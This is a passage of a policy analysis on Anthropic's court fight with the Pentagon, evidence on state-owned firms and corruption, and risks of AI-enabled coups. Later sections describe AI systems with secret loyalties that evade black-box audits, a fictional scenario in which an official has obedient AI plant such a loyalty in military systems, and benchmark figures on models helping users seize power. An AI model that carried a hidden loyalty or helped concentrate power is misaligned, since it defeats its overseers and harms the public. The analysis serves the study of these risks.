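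The majority's reading is very broad, because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests and almost every supplier decides what its product can do. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the court took key parts of its reasoning from a dictionary, even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic also complains in its request that the majority excused the Pentagon's procedural failures because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. This test is worrying because it gives the least protection against officials who have already decided.

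On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. The September ruling stands until the full court acts. Agencies outside the Pentagon may use Claude.

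### Who should set the terms of military use

The government argues that voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but did not elect Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A company that can veto lawful operations has some of the power of a public official without facing voters.

Supporters also make the practical argument that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer (2026) argues this in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank aligned with Trump, but accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. In November Michael gave weapons development and battlefield management as examples of what Anthropic wouldn't allow, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain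 Risk* (2026). RedState's account of the case, however, lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had permitted.

Ball concedes that the Pentagon may insist on all lawful uses, though he considers the phrase odd in a contract. The administration decides for itself what is lawful until a court stops it. He objects mainly to the punishment. He thinks the government was telling companies that it would try to destroy them if they refused its terms, which threatens private property and, if the motive was political, free speech. He also fears that foreign customers will stop seeing American technology companies as independent of the US government.

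I think the government is right that a company shouldn't have the final say over military operations. But that doesn't justify punishing a supplier for declining to take part, especially one that had offered to help the Pentagon switch to a competitor. The democratic argument is also weakest for domestic mass surveillance, which Anthropic refused to support. The surveillance would be secret, so voters would have little chance of finding out about it and removing the officials responsible.

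Congress could settle the matter better than either side by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. A law would bind every supplier and administration, whereas Anthropic's contract restricted only the Pentagon's use of Claude. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) lists legislation on sensitive uses of AI among Congress's options.

### How well the courts worked

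The California case forced the government to produce its reasons, which proved weak, and to retreat from Hegseth's original threat. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* records that government lawyers told the court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. A judge with access to documents can evidently make it much more likely that officials will be found out.

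The courts' speed was more of a problem. Anthropic got its first court order 17 days after suing, which is fast for a court, but the restrictions the Commerce Department placed on its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June lasted only 18 days. Even an equally quick challenge would have succeeded only about a day before the government lifted the restrictions.

Anthropic was also an unusually strong plaintiff. Its revenue was already running at $14 billion a year in February, so it could afford to refuse the contract and pay for two lawsuits. In November it went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A smaller developer facing the same ultimatum might well have given in without going to court.

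Even Anthropic didn't change what the military may do. The Congressional Research Service notes that by May the Pentagon had arranged to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. The two cases decided how the government may treat a supplier but left open whether it may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing.

Outside groups can sometimes sue when no company will. In September Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on future military technology whose leaders include Elon Musk. Three watchdog organisations sued the Pentagon over the panel's closed meetings. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that on 23 November, a week after the groups asked, a judge ordered that the panel's emails, drafts and messages be preserved. The groups could sue because they knew the panel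 existed and because a 1972 law requires many advisory panels to meet in public.

If the government had owned Anthropic, there would probably have been no lawsuit. Amodei would have been an official refusing an order, and the president could have replaced him immediately. As Lin wrote in the order, the government may restrict its employees' speech in ways that would be unconstitutional for the general public. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. The head of a nationalised laboratory who warned superiors that a model was unfit to choose targets would therefore have much weaker grounds to sue than Anthropic had.

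## How state ownership has worked under clean and corrupt governments

Governments have owned power stations, railways, mines and oil companies for generations, so there is a fair amount of evidence on whether honest governments run companies better than corrupt ones.

### Cutting costs and improving quality

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) asks when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a contractor. It first assumes a government that wants what the public wants. The service's manager can work on cutting costs or improving quality. No contract can cover everything the manager might do, and the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

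A private contractor owns the facility, so it can cut costs without permission and keep the whole saving, even if quality suffers. To earn anything from an improvement, it has to negotiate a higher price with the government, and under the model's assumptions they split the gain equally. A public manager needs permission for both kinds of change. The government weighs the damage against the saving before it agrees, so the manager shares only in the net gain. The manager's share shrinks if the government could have someone else carry out the idea.

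Suppose a manager could find a cost cut that saves $10 million but does $8 million of damage, or an improvement worth $10 million:

| | Cost cut | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to society | $2 million | $10 million |
| Reward to a private contractor | $10 million | $5 million |
| Reward to a public manager whom nobody can replace | $1 million | $5 million |
| Reward to a public manager without whom the government could get half the gain | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |

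In this model, a private contractor puts too much effort into cutting costs, while a public manager usually puts too little into either cutting costs or making improvements. Private provision is always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower. Public provision works best when the harm from cost cuts is nearly as large as the savings, and either improvements matter little or public managers have strong incentives to make them. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* disputes part of this, and attributes public managers' weak incentives to the government's willingness to relax their budgets.

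A frontier developer could save money by shortening its safety tests, and a contract could hardly specify every test for a model that doesn't exist yet, which is an argument for public ownership. The argument for private ownership is that innovation matters a great deal in AI. Hart and colleagues preferred private companies for designing weapons, because innovation is so valuable there and a contract can set performance tests. They wouldn't privatise the armed forces, because a government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason but would have to wait for a private army to break its contract, which might be too late. Frontier AI is currently more like weapons design, though that could change if developers began operating systems that could use force on their own.

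### Why corruption can favour public ownership

Hart and colleagues then drop the assumption that politicians are honest. Suppose a politician who takes bribes can either sell a prison to a private company or appoint a public warden. The company's owner expects to keep half the value the contract creates and will pay up to that much to get the prison. The warden has no job security and expects to gain nothing, so nobody will pay to become warden. The politician therefore sells the prison even if public provision would be better.

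Patronage, the use of public jobs and money to reward supporters, has the opposite effect. Politicians who want to hire their supporters, or pay them above the market rate, can do it more easily on the public payroll, so they keep too many services in public hands.

A government that owns no AI developers still has to buy from them and enforce its contracts with them, and it can be corrupt or incompetent at both, which complicates the reform-first argument. Hart and colleagues describe Esmor, a company that ran a detention centre in New Jersey for the US immigration service. Esmor saved money by hiring guards who had looked after warehouses, and it told its guards not to share information with the immigration officers on site. The immigration service did too little to enforce the contract. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

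The case for state ownership of frontier AI depends heavily on the kind of corruption a country has. Keeping AI private may make things worse if officials mostly sell contracts, but owning AI developers would give officials who mostly reward their supporters more to hand out.

*Politicians and Firms* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1994) collects examples of the second problem. The Italian state steel company built plants that never produced anything and existed to put people on the payroll. French politicians chose to build Concorde rather than a jet with a wider market. The state bank Crédit Lyonnais lost billions on doubtful loans to friends of the Socialist Party. Politicians who owned an AI developer would probably care less about jobs than about where it built data centres, who got its best models first and what voters heard about the government from those models.

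In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a firm becomes less efficient and corruption increases when politicians keep control of it, for example through regulation, while private shareholders receive the profits. Private owners will pay politicians to leave them alone because they have profits to protect. If managers and politicians can bribe each other without limit, it makes no difference who formally owns or controls the firm, because the two sides will strike the same bargain either way. On this account, partial control of AI developers by a corrupt government isn't necessarily safer than nationalisation.

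### What corruption costs state companies

The broadest direct test is an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, *Governance and State-Owned Enterprises* (Baum, Hackney and colleagues, 2019). It examined the accounts of state-owned electricity, gas, water, transport, mining and oil firms in 88 countries between 2000 and 2016. It measured corruption with an index, based mainly on surveys of perceptions, that runs from −2.5 for the most corrupt countries to 2.5 for the cleanest.

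A country's corruption score barely changes from year to year, so following firms over time would reveal little about the effect of corruption. The economists first removed the effects of factors that change, such as a firm's debts and economic growth. They then compared each firm's lasting performance with its country's corruption score, adjusting for average income and how easy it is to start a business there.

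State companies did better in cleaner countries on every measure. The study estimates what would happen if a typical country in the most corrupt group improved to the level of the middle group:

- Return on equity, which is profit as a share of the owners' capital, would rise from 0.4% to 1.6%.
- Labour costs would fall from about 38% of revenue to 33%.
- Sales per worker would rise tenfold, from roughly $20,000 to $200,000.

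The last estimate is hard to believe, because sales per worker in the middle group are only about $80,000.

The comparison with private firms in the same industries, which covers 2007 to 2016, is more useful. Private firms sell more per worker, but their lead shrinks as corruption falls. The estimates imply a lead of about $102,000 per worker at a corruption score of 0, where higher scores mean less corruption. The lead is $34,000 at a score of 1, roughly where the United States stood in the early 2020s, and disappears at 1.5, a score that the Nordic countries exceed. But even at the clean end of the scale, private firms' return on equity is about five percentage points higher. That doesn't prove that state companies are badly run, since governments often make them keep prices low.

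Clean countries also tend to have better courts and schools, so the study can't establish how much of the difference is due to corruption itself. Evidence from within one country helps address this problem. Baum and colleagues cite research finding that shares in Chinese state companies rose relative to others in the days around China's 2012 announcement of an anti-corruption campaign, and that the companies' returns improved from 2013. In 2021, Katarzyna Szarzec and colleagues found similarly that the effect of state-owned enterprises on economic growth in Europe depended on the quality of a country's institutions.

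The evidence that reform improves state companies is weaker. Between 2002 and 2017, most IMF loan programmes required changes to state companies, such as outside audits. A study of these programmes found that return on equity improved by about half a percentage point more with each extra governance reform, but it found no systematic difference between reforms that governments completed and those they didn't. Something else about the programmes, perhaps higher electricity prices, may explain part of the gain.

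Employees of state companies also feature prominently in bribery cases. The OECD (2014), an organisation of mostly rich countries, analysed 427 enforcement actions for bribing foreign officials that ended between 1999 and mid-2014. State company employees were bribed in 27% of cases and received about 80% of the money, which the OECD calls a very rough estimate. One scheme accounted for $1.4 billion of the $3.1 billion in known bribes, but even if all of that went to state company employees, they would still have received about 64% of the rest.

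These figures don't show that state companies are more corrupt than private ones, because the offence covers only bribes to public officials. A manager at a private company who took the same money wouldn't be counted. A clean government can still own a corrupt company. Telia, a telecommunications company partly owned by the Swedish and Finnish governments, paid bribes in Uzbekistan from at least 2007 to 2010 to win business that brought in more than $2.5 billion.

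### Oil money and institutions

Whoever controls oil, like whoever controls frontier AI, may receive enormous income without needing many workers or taxpayers. Economists have long debated the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow slowly. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik argue in *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006) that it depends on institutions. They write that resources raise national income where the law protects business, because they attract talented people into production, but lower it where seizing wealth is more profitable than producing it, because the same people are drawn into fighting over the proceeds.

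They tested this on 87 countries by checking whether the relation between resources and growth changed with the quality of institutions. It did, but resources stopped harming growth only in the 15 countries near the top of the institutional scale. A companion article, *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik 2006), discusses the possibility that resources also make bad institutions worse. A country would then suffer both slower growth and worse institutions, and reform would become harder after the money arrived.

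Norway and Malaysia show how clean or corrupt government can affect public investment funds. Norway's oil fund is worth around $2 trillion. Parliament approves its broad rules, the finance ministry writes its mandate and the central bank invests the money. The fund buys only foreign assets, so ministers can't use it to prop up Norwegian companies. It also publishes every holding. A guideline limits what the government may spend from the fund over time to its expected real return, currently about 3% a year.

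Malaysia's 1MDB, a state development fund founded in 2009 and financed mostly by borrowing, gave one person far more power. Najib Razak was prime minister, finance minister and chair of the fund's board of advisers, and major decisions needed his written approval. American prosecutors allege that officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion, and about $681 million went into Najib's personal bank account. He said the money was a gift from a Saudi donor. In 2015, while the attorney general was investigating, Najib replaced him, and the successor cleared Najib of wrongdoing. The government then classified the auditor general's report as an official secret. Voters voted out Najib's coalition in 2018, and courts later convicted him.

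Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, which supports the case for reforming first. In Malaysia, however, Najib also chaired Khazanah, an older state fund that had no comparable scandal. Professional managers and ordinary controls seem to have protected Khazanah reasonably well under the same prime minister. Reformers might therefore be able to make one institution safe enough to hold valuable assets long before they could make the whole government honest.

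### AI as a new source of state income

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends the resource argument to AI that can do most human jobs. Governments now build schools and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If AI did most of the work, states would get their income from a few AI companies and would have much less reason to invest in people. Citizens would also lose the bargaining power of being able to withhold their labour.

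The argument supports having strong institutions before the money arrives more than it opposes nationalisation, because it applies whether governments own the companies or tax them. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the resource curse. They cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already strongly democratic avoided the harm.

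The United States is still a long way from depending on AI income. Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil. The US federal government collects roughly $5 trillion a year, so the same share would be $1.5 trillion. If the government owned half of every frontier developer, the developers would have to pay $3 trillion a year in dividends for it to receive that much.

Simon Lermen, commenting on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse*, objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison of them to prove that institutions were decisive. Drago and Laine also discuss a closer match, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received about $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had been autocracies since they were very poor. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while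 infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109.

Neither country had competitive elections, so elections can't explain the difference. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two, argue that a serious threat of revolt pushed Oman's rulers to provide for the population. Drago and Laine doubt that this would work under advanced AI, since a government with automated surveillance and weapons would have less to fear from a revolt.

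### Chinese state control of AI developers

China is the largest current example of a government without competitive elections controlling advanced AI developers. Most of its leading developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, are private companies, but the state controls them through several channels.

The first is permission to release. Rules in force since August 2023 require AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before the public can use them. Their output must uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard requires developers to build a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions that it should answer, including some about Chinese politics and history. The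 second requirement stops developers from satisfying the censors with a model that avoids politics altogether.

Small shareholdings give the Chinese government another way to influence companies. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and got one of the subsidiary's three board seats. A stake that size brings in almost no money, which suggests that the government bought it for influence. Officials also influence which chips companies buy, and they have reportedly advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States.

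The threat of government action lies behind all this. In November 2020 regulators stopped a record share sale by the financial technology company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators in a speech the previous month. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon when officials punished it, but a Chinese company has no independent court in which to challenge the Communist Party's leaders.

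This control hasn't prevented Chinese developers from building excellent models. China's record is worse in computer chips, where the state has invested much more of its own money. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company in which a state university held a majority, defaulted on its debts in 2020. In 2025, a court gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption. One of Unigroup's subsidiaries did become a strong maker of memory chips. The state's larger financial role may partly explain the worse record in chips, but advanced chips are also harder to make than AI models, and American export controls have held the industry back.

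China's government gets both capable AI and political obedience from the same companies, so its example does not support the view that unaccountable control fails on its own. The main harm is to people who want to ask a model about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, or who might one day need protection from a state that uses these models against them. Profit and productivity figures do not include that harm.

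### Where the comparison with frontier AI breaks down

The IMF study averages over thousands of companies, only one of them American. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so a single bad appointment could outweigh any average tendency. The state companies in the study could also be compared with private firms in the same business. A single national project would have no domestic competitor, so officials and voters could not easily tell whether it was doing badly.

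Frontier AI also changes much faster than water supply. An overstaffed waterworks that takes a year to approve new equipment will still deliver water, but an AI developer with the same delay could fall several model generations behind. The cross-country figures therefore probably understate how much patronage and slow decisions would harm a state-owned AI developer.

An unaccountable government might run a frontier AI project fairly well because of its military value. A government can tolerate a badly run airline for decades, but it has strong reasons to find competent people for a project that might decide a war. The Soviet Union ran much of its economy poorly and still tested an atomic bomb in 1949. Government control would be more dangerous in this case, because the project would be well run and military secrecy would make abuses harder to discover.

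AI researchers can leave if the government takes over their employer. In Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, people who are hard to replace have good incentives even as public employees, because they can bargain for a share of what they create. But a government bound by civil service pay scales couldn't match private companies' offers, and many researchers would resign rather than work for a government they distrusted. Officials who seized a developer for corrupt ends might get its models and computers without the people needed to build the next version. This protection against corrupt seizure will weaken as AI does more of the research.

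## Whether control could be taken back

Governments have often taken over companies and later returned them to private control. President Woodrow Wilson took over the American railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in March 1920, under a law that limited government control to the war and a short period after it. Britain nationalised its main steel companies in 1951, began selling them in 1953, nationalised them again in 1967 and sold them again in 1988. The US Treasury bought most of General Motors in 2009 and had sold its last shares by the end of 2013. In all three cases, voters could still remove the government that controlled the companies.

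Emergency powers have been harder to end. Every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the national emergency that Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it. Trump did so in 2019, when Congress tried to end the emergency he had declared over the Mexican border.

The reform-first argument depends heavily on how long a bad government could keep control of frontier AI. Suppose that in the argument's simple model, the gain from good officials is still 100 and the value of private control is still 20, but bad officials do harm worth 10 a year. If voters can remove them after four years, the harm is 40, and a transfer is worthwhile if the chance that officials serve the public exceeds 43%. If nobody can remove them for forty years, the harm is 400 and the chance has to exceed 84%. Many people would trust their government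 enough to meet the first threshold but not the second.

### Why rulers need other people

A ruler who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers to enforce the decision, civil servants to run the country and taxpayers to fund it, and any of them can refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. Governments extended political rights partly because they needed motivated soldiers, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police.

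Whether soldiers refuse depends heavily on what they expect other soldiers to do. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they think will win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers start to believe it and act on it. A tenth of the army can be enough for a coup if the rest are unsure what their colleagues think.

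Soldiers' loyalty to the Constitution protects the United States in the same way, because they expect other soldiers to be loyal to it too. Civilians can also make a coup fail after it has succeeded militarily. Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back because public discontent was so widespread.

Elected leaders can dismantle the checks on their own power, which political scientists call an executive coup. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Davidson thinks established democracies are more vulnerable to an executive coup than to a military takeover. But a leader who attempts one still needs many helpers and has to give them a plausible justification for each step.

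An illegal plan is generally much safer for the plotters when it needs fewer people. Suppose a plan needs thirty people, each of whom has a 10% chance of refusing or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all thirty go along with it is only 4%. If AI did the work of twenty-five of them, the chance that the remaining five all go along would be 59%. These figures are rough, because real people watch one another and so don't decide independently.

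### How AI could replace them

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen once AI surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots that replace soldiers. The danger it describes in most detail is that leaders could replace their staff with AI workers that obey them personally.

This could happen without anyone planning a coup. The president is the commander-in-chief and could reasonably ask that military robots follow presidential orders. If a war seemed close, the armed forces might deploy the robots before anyone had settled how they should respond to illegal orders. A good rule is also hard to write. Robots that always obey could carry out a coup, but commanders may not trust robots that decide for themselves whether an order is lawful.

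Kulveit and colleagues argue that automating a government's security forces would weaken a protection against mistreatment. At present, soldiers and police come from the same population as the people they police, and if the government treated people too badly, they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. The protection could weaken without anyone wanting more power, because governments would automate to save money and keep up with rivals, and would gradually need their citizens less. A population might find this harder to resist than a coup, because no single step would obviously be the one to oppose.

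AI workers might also have secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to serve one person or group against the system's stated purpose. An army could test such a system, find nothing wrong and deploy it widely, while the system remained ready to help someone outside the chain of command. Forethought considers executives of AI companies the most likely to build in such a loyalty, though officials or foreign governments could also do it. If AI systems build their own successors, they might pass the loyalty on.

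In the first experiment of its kind, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that testing models from the outside mostly missed a secret loyalty, but checking the training data caught it. Inspectors would therefore need a developer's internal records, which a government project could classify.

The remaining danger is that a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. Fewer companies will be able to compete as costs rise, and a developer whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead. Access could also narrow inside a developer. Many researchers now need the developer's best models to do their jobs, but if it automated their work, it could restrict those models to its senior leaders. A head of state with sole access to such models could use them to win elections, find legal loopholes and outmanoeuvre opponents. Much of this advantage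 would disappear if the opponents had similar models.

In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the United States puts all frontier AI development under one appointed official in 2030. The official replaces the researchers with obedient AI, has it build a secret loyalty into military systems, and then overthrows the president. A president who created such a project to gain power could instead lose power to the person running it.

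### Whether AI systems would refuse

AI systems might replace some of the protection that people now provide, since developers train them to refuse certain requests. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested this by sending 576 requests for help in shifting power to 24 American and Chinese models. The models refused 3% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense and 24% of requests to take it from someone else. They refused 14% of requests to take power from one person and 41% of requests to take it from a whole society. They also refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which would matter if a leader carried out a plan through such agents.

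A refusal rate of 41% is low for a safeguard against tyranny, but the test wasn't designed to represent coups. The requests didn't specify illegal methods, and many were about ordinary workplaces or markets, where a helpful answer may be proper. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed some answers.

A more serious weakness is that whoever controls the developer can change how often its models refuse. Employees of AI companies already have access to versions with few safeguards, and a government that owned a developer could train a version for its own use. Copies of a model are also much less independent than people, so a thousand copies will mostly make the same decision. And a leader who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again with a fresh copy, whereas a soldier who has refused an illegal order remembers it and can warn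 others.

### States that are too strong or too weak

Keeping frontier AI away from the government has its own dangers. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally powerful. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses people. (Leviathan is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.) A state that is too weak becomes an "absent Leviathan" that can't keep order or protect anyone's rights.

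AI could give the state far more capacity for surveillance, or it could spread to companies and other groups so quickly that the state loses its authority over them. A government too weak to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model would probably also be too weak to stop the company's leaders from seizing power.

The balance has shifted before, when industrial work brought people together in ways that made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. Democratic governments responded partly with social insurance and formal collective bargaining. But the corridor is more useful for describing the two dangers than for choosing a policy. Its position differs between countries and changes with technology, so people can defend very different policies as a way back into it.

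### One project or several

The analysis most relevant to a single national project is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson. They compare one Western project with several and find a clear direction for only two of the four main effects:

| Issue | Likely effect of a single project | Why it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | Less of it | Regulation could also reduce racing, and competition sometimes encourages safety |
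| Racing with China | Unclear | Pooled chips could speed up the United States, but bureaucracy could slow it and China could speed up too |
| Protection against theft | Unclear | There would be fewer systems to defend, but attackers would try harder |
| Concentration of power | More of it | Power might become concentrated anyway, and a well-designed project would limit it |

A single project would remove competitors, who have the expertise and motive to expose its malpractice. It would also have less reason to sell its best models widely, so everyone else would fall further behind. And it would work more closely with the government than several companies could, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

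Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a single project would be worse overall because it would concentrate power. They stress that this is very uncertain and list several ways they could be wrong. It may be impossible to protect several projects from spies, or regulation may fail to restrain the race between companies. China may not speed up much in response to a single project. They also put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals below 10%. Someone who thinks that figure is 50%, and that a single project would be safer, could accept the rest of their analysis and still prefer one project.

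A government could promise to build checks into a single project, but Forethought doubts they would last. Several companies have to compete to survive, whereas a single project would share access or accept limits only as a matter of policy, which can change. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it was powerful.

If that doubt is right, it also weakens the case for reforming first. Reform can improve the government that takes control, but a later government could use that control to undo the reform. That would be an argument for never creating a single project, even after reform.

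*AI-Enabled Coups* is more hopeful. It points out that a leader can't remove every safeguard alone, and that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. The most durable safeguards are probably those that other people control, such as a company's contract terms or a rival's equally capable model.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that an independent developer can take the government to court, but also that the military can turn to the developer's rivals. Competing developers may therefore be more useful for exposing abuses than for preventing them by refusing to help.

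### Developing frontier AI in secret

A government can't be made to give up a capability that nobody outside it knows about. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that secrecy is likely without deliberate efforts to prevent it. He guessed that the public typically learned of a new capability three to nine months after a company first had it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to extend that delay for fear of public anger, competitors and being shut down.

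Kokotajlo also expects such a project to tell the White House. A president who learned of it from a whistleblower might close it down, but one who was already involved would see the whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would then decide whether the most powerful AI systems were safe. They could easily be wrong, and even if they were right, they would have extraordinary power. They might be tempted to keep that power if they feared going on trial for their reckless decisions.

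Kokotajlo once favoured secrecy because he thought openness would intensify the race to build AGI. He now thinks rivals are racing about as hard as they can anyway, and that secrecy would do little to stop China from learning about the work. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from most of Congress but not from Soviet spies. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI developers assume China has already penetrated their companies. This claim is second-hand, but if it is right, secrecy mainly hides the work from the public in the developers' own country.

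He would still keep the models' weights secure. But he wants developers to disclose what their internal systems can do, give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access, and publish their reasons for believing the systems are safe. The American government's 30-day process for early access to new models falls well short of this, since it informs officials but not the public and covers only models that a developer is about to release.

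A commenter on the post objected that openness wouldn't change who decides the AI's goals. If developers told the president, the president would take over, and if they told the public, the government would step in anyway. The commenter is right that information alone doesn't give voters any power, but underrates the timing of disclosure. Voters who learn of a project early can still use elections, courts and strikes to influence it.

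### Company leaders and the pace of AI

Most of these dangers could also come from private companies. Forethought lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, and considers the risk serious even if several companies have similar capabilities. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that also publishes research, mentions a scenario in which one company's AI pulls so far ahead that its executives come to dominate the United States and then the world.

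Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that some safeguards may only move the risk from one group to another. Government oversight makes a takeover by a company less likely but gives officials more power to abuse. Checks for secret loyalties could prevent a company from staging a coup, but they could also stop it from secretly adding a way to switch off its systems if a government misused them.

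A head of state, however, already commands an army and can often make a seizure of power look legal, while a company's leaders would need to acquire an army. Government control therefore looks more dangerous than company control as long as states hold most armed force. That would change if a company's AI could design and build weapons quickly.

Having several competing developers does not guarantee protection against abuse either. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six AI systems that authorities already use, including licence-plate readers in the United States and facial-recognition vans in Britain. Centralised systems under security agencies often escaped formal oversight. Where many organisations shared a system, responsibility was spread so widely that it was hard to hold anyone to account. The researchers chose systems with plenty of public documentation,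 so the study can't show how common such problems are. But it suggests that AI can weaken accountability without a robot army or a single project.

The more extreme scenarios depend on how fast AI improves and how widely people share it. In December 2025 Hadshar said she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its current level. Models have improved a lot since then, but armies still rely on human soldiers. Slow progress would give rivals and regulators time to catch up with the leader, but fast progress could make a lead of a few months decisive, especially if the leader keeps its best models to itself.

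*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentrated power doesn't by itself lead to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone predicting either has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. Stead and Hobbs partly answer this objection in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They count a concentration of power as extreme only if a small group uses AI to gain power, severely disempowers most people and becomes impossible to remove. Leaders could become impossible to remove if they no longer needed allies who might depose them or workers who might strike, or if no rival could match their AI.

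These arguments come from a small field. *Extreme power concentration* (2026) names only three groups that do most of the work, apart from scattered individuals. Davidson and Hadshar wrote or contributed to several of the analyses above, and Stead and Hobbs thank Hadshar for comments on theirs. The agreement among these analyses is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

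Past cases give some reason to think a bad government's control wouldn't be permanent. Hadshar points out that other countries conquered Nazi Germany and that the Soviet Union lost a long competition with rival powers. An American project wouldn't end such competition unless it also gave the United States lasting dominance over China and everyone else. But foreign rivals can take decades to bring down a bad government, and in the example at the start, forty years was enough to raise the threshold for trusting officials to 84%.

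## What transparency and anti-corruption reforms have achieved

A voter who has to be 84% sure of the people in office needs either better officials or better evidence about the current ones, and advocates of transparency expect it to provide both. Researchers have tested several transparency reforms in randomised trials, though mostly on small-town mayors and village officials, who have far less to gain from abusing their position than someone controlling frontier AI.

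### Random audits

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing towns by lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. Auditors went through the accounts, inspected building work and talked to residents. The government then published their findings and sent them to the media.

Ferraz and Finan's *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008) compared mayors with equally bad audit reports, some from towns audited before the mayoral elections of October 2004, where voters knew the findings, and others from towns audited afterwards. Among mayors with two corruption violations, those audited before the vote were about seven percentage points less likely to win re-election. The effect was larger in towns with a local radio station. Voters were therefore punishing corrupt mayors less than two years after the programme began, which is very fast for an anti-corruption reform.

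The audit lottery sometimes picked the same town twice. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) used these repeat audits to test whether an audit changed later behaviour. Towns with a past audit had 8% less corruption than towns without one, and were 20% more likely to face legal action afterwards. According to their model, most of the reduction came from fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. Publishing the same reports would probably have achieved much less in a country where prosecutors rarely acted on them.

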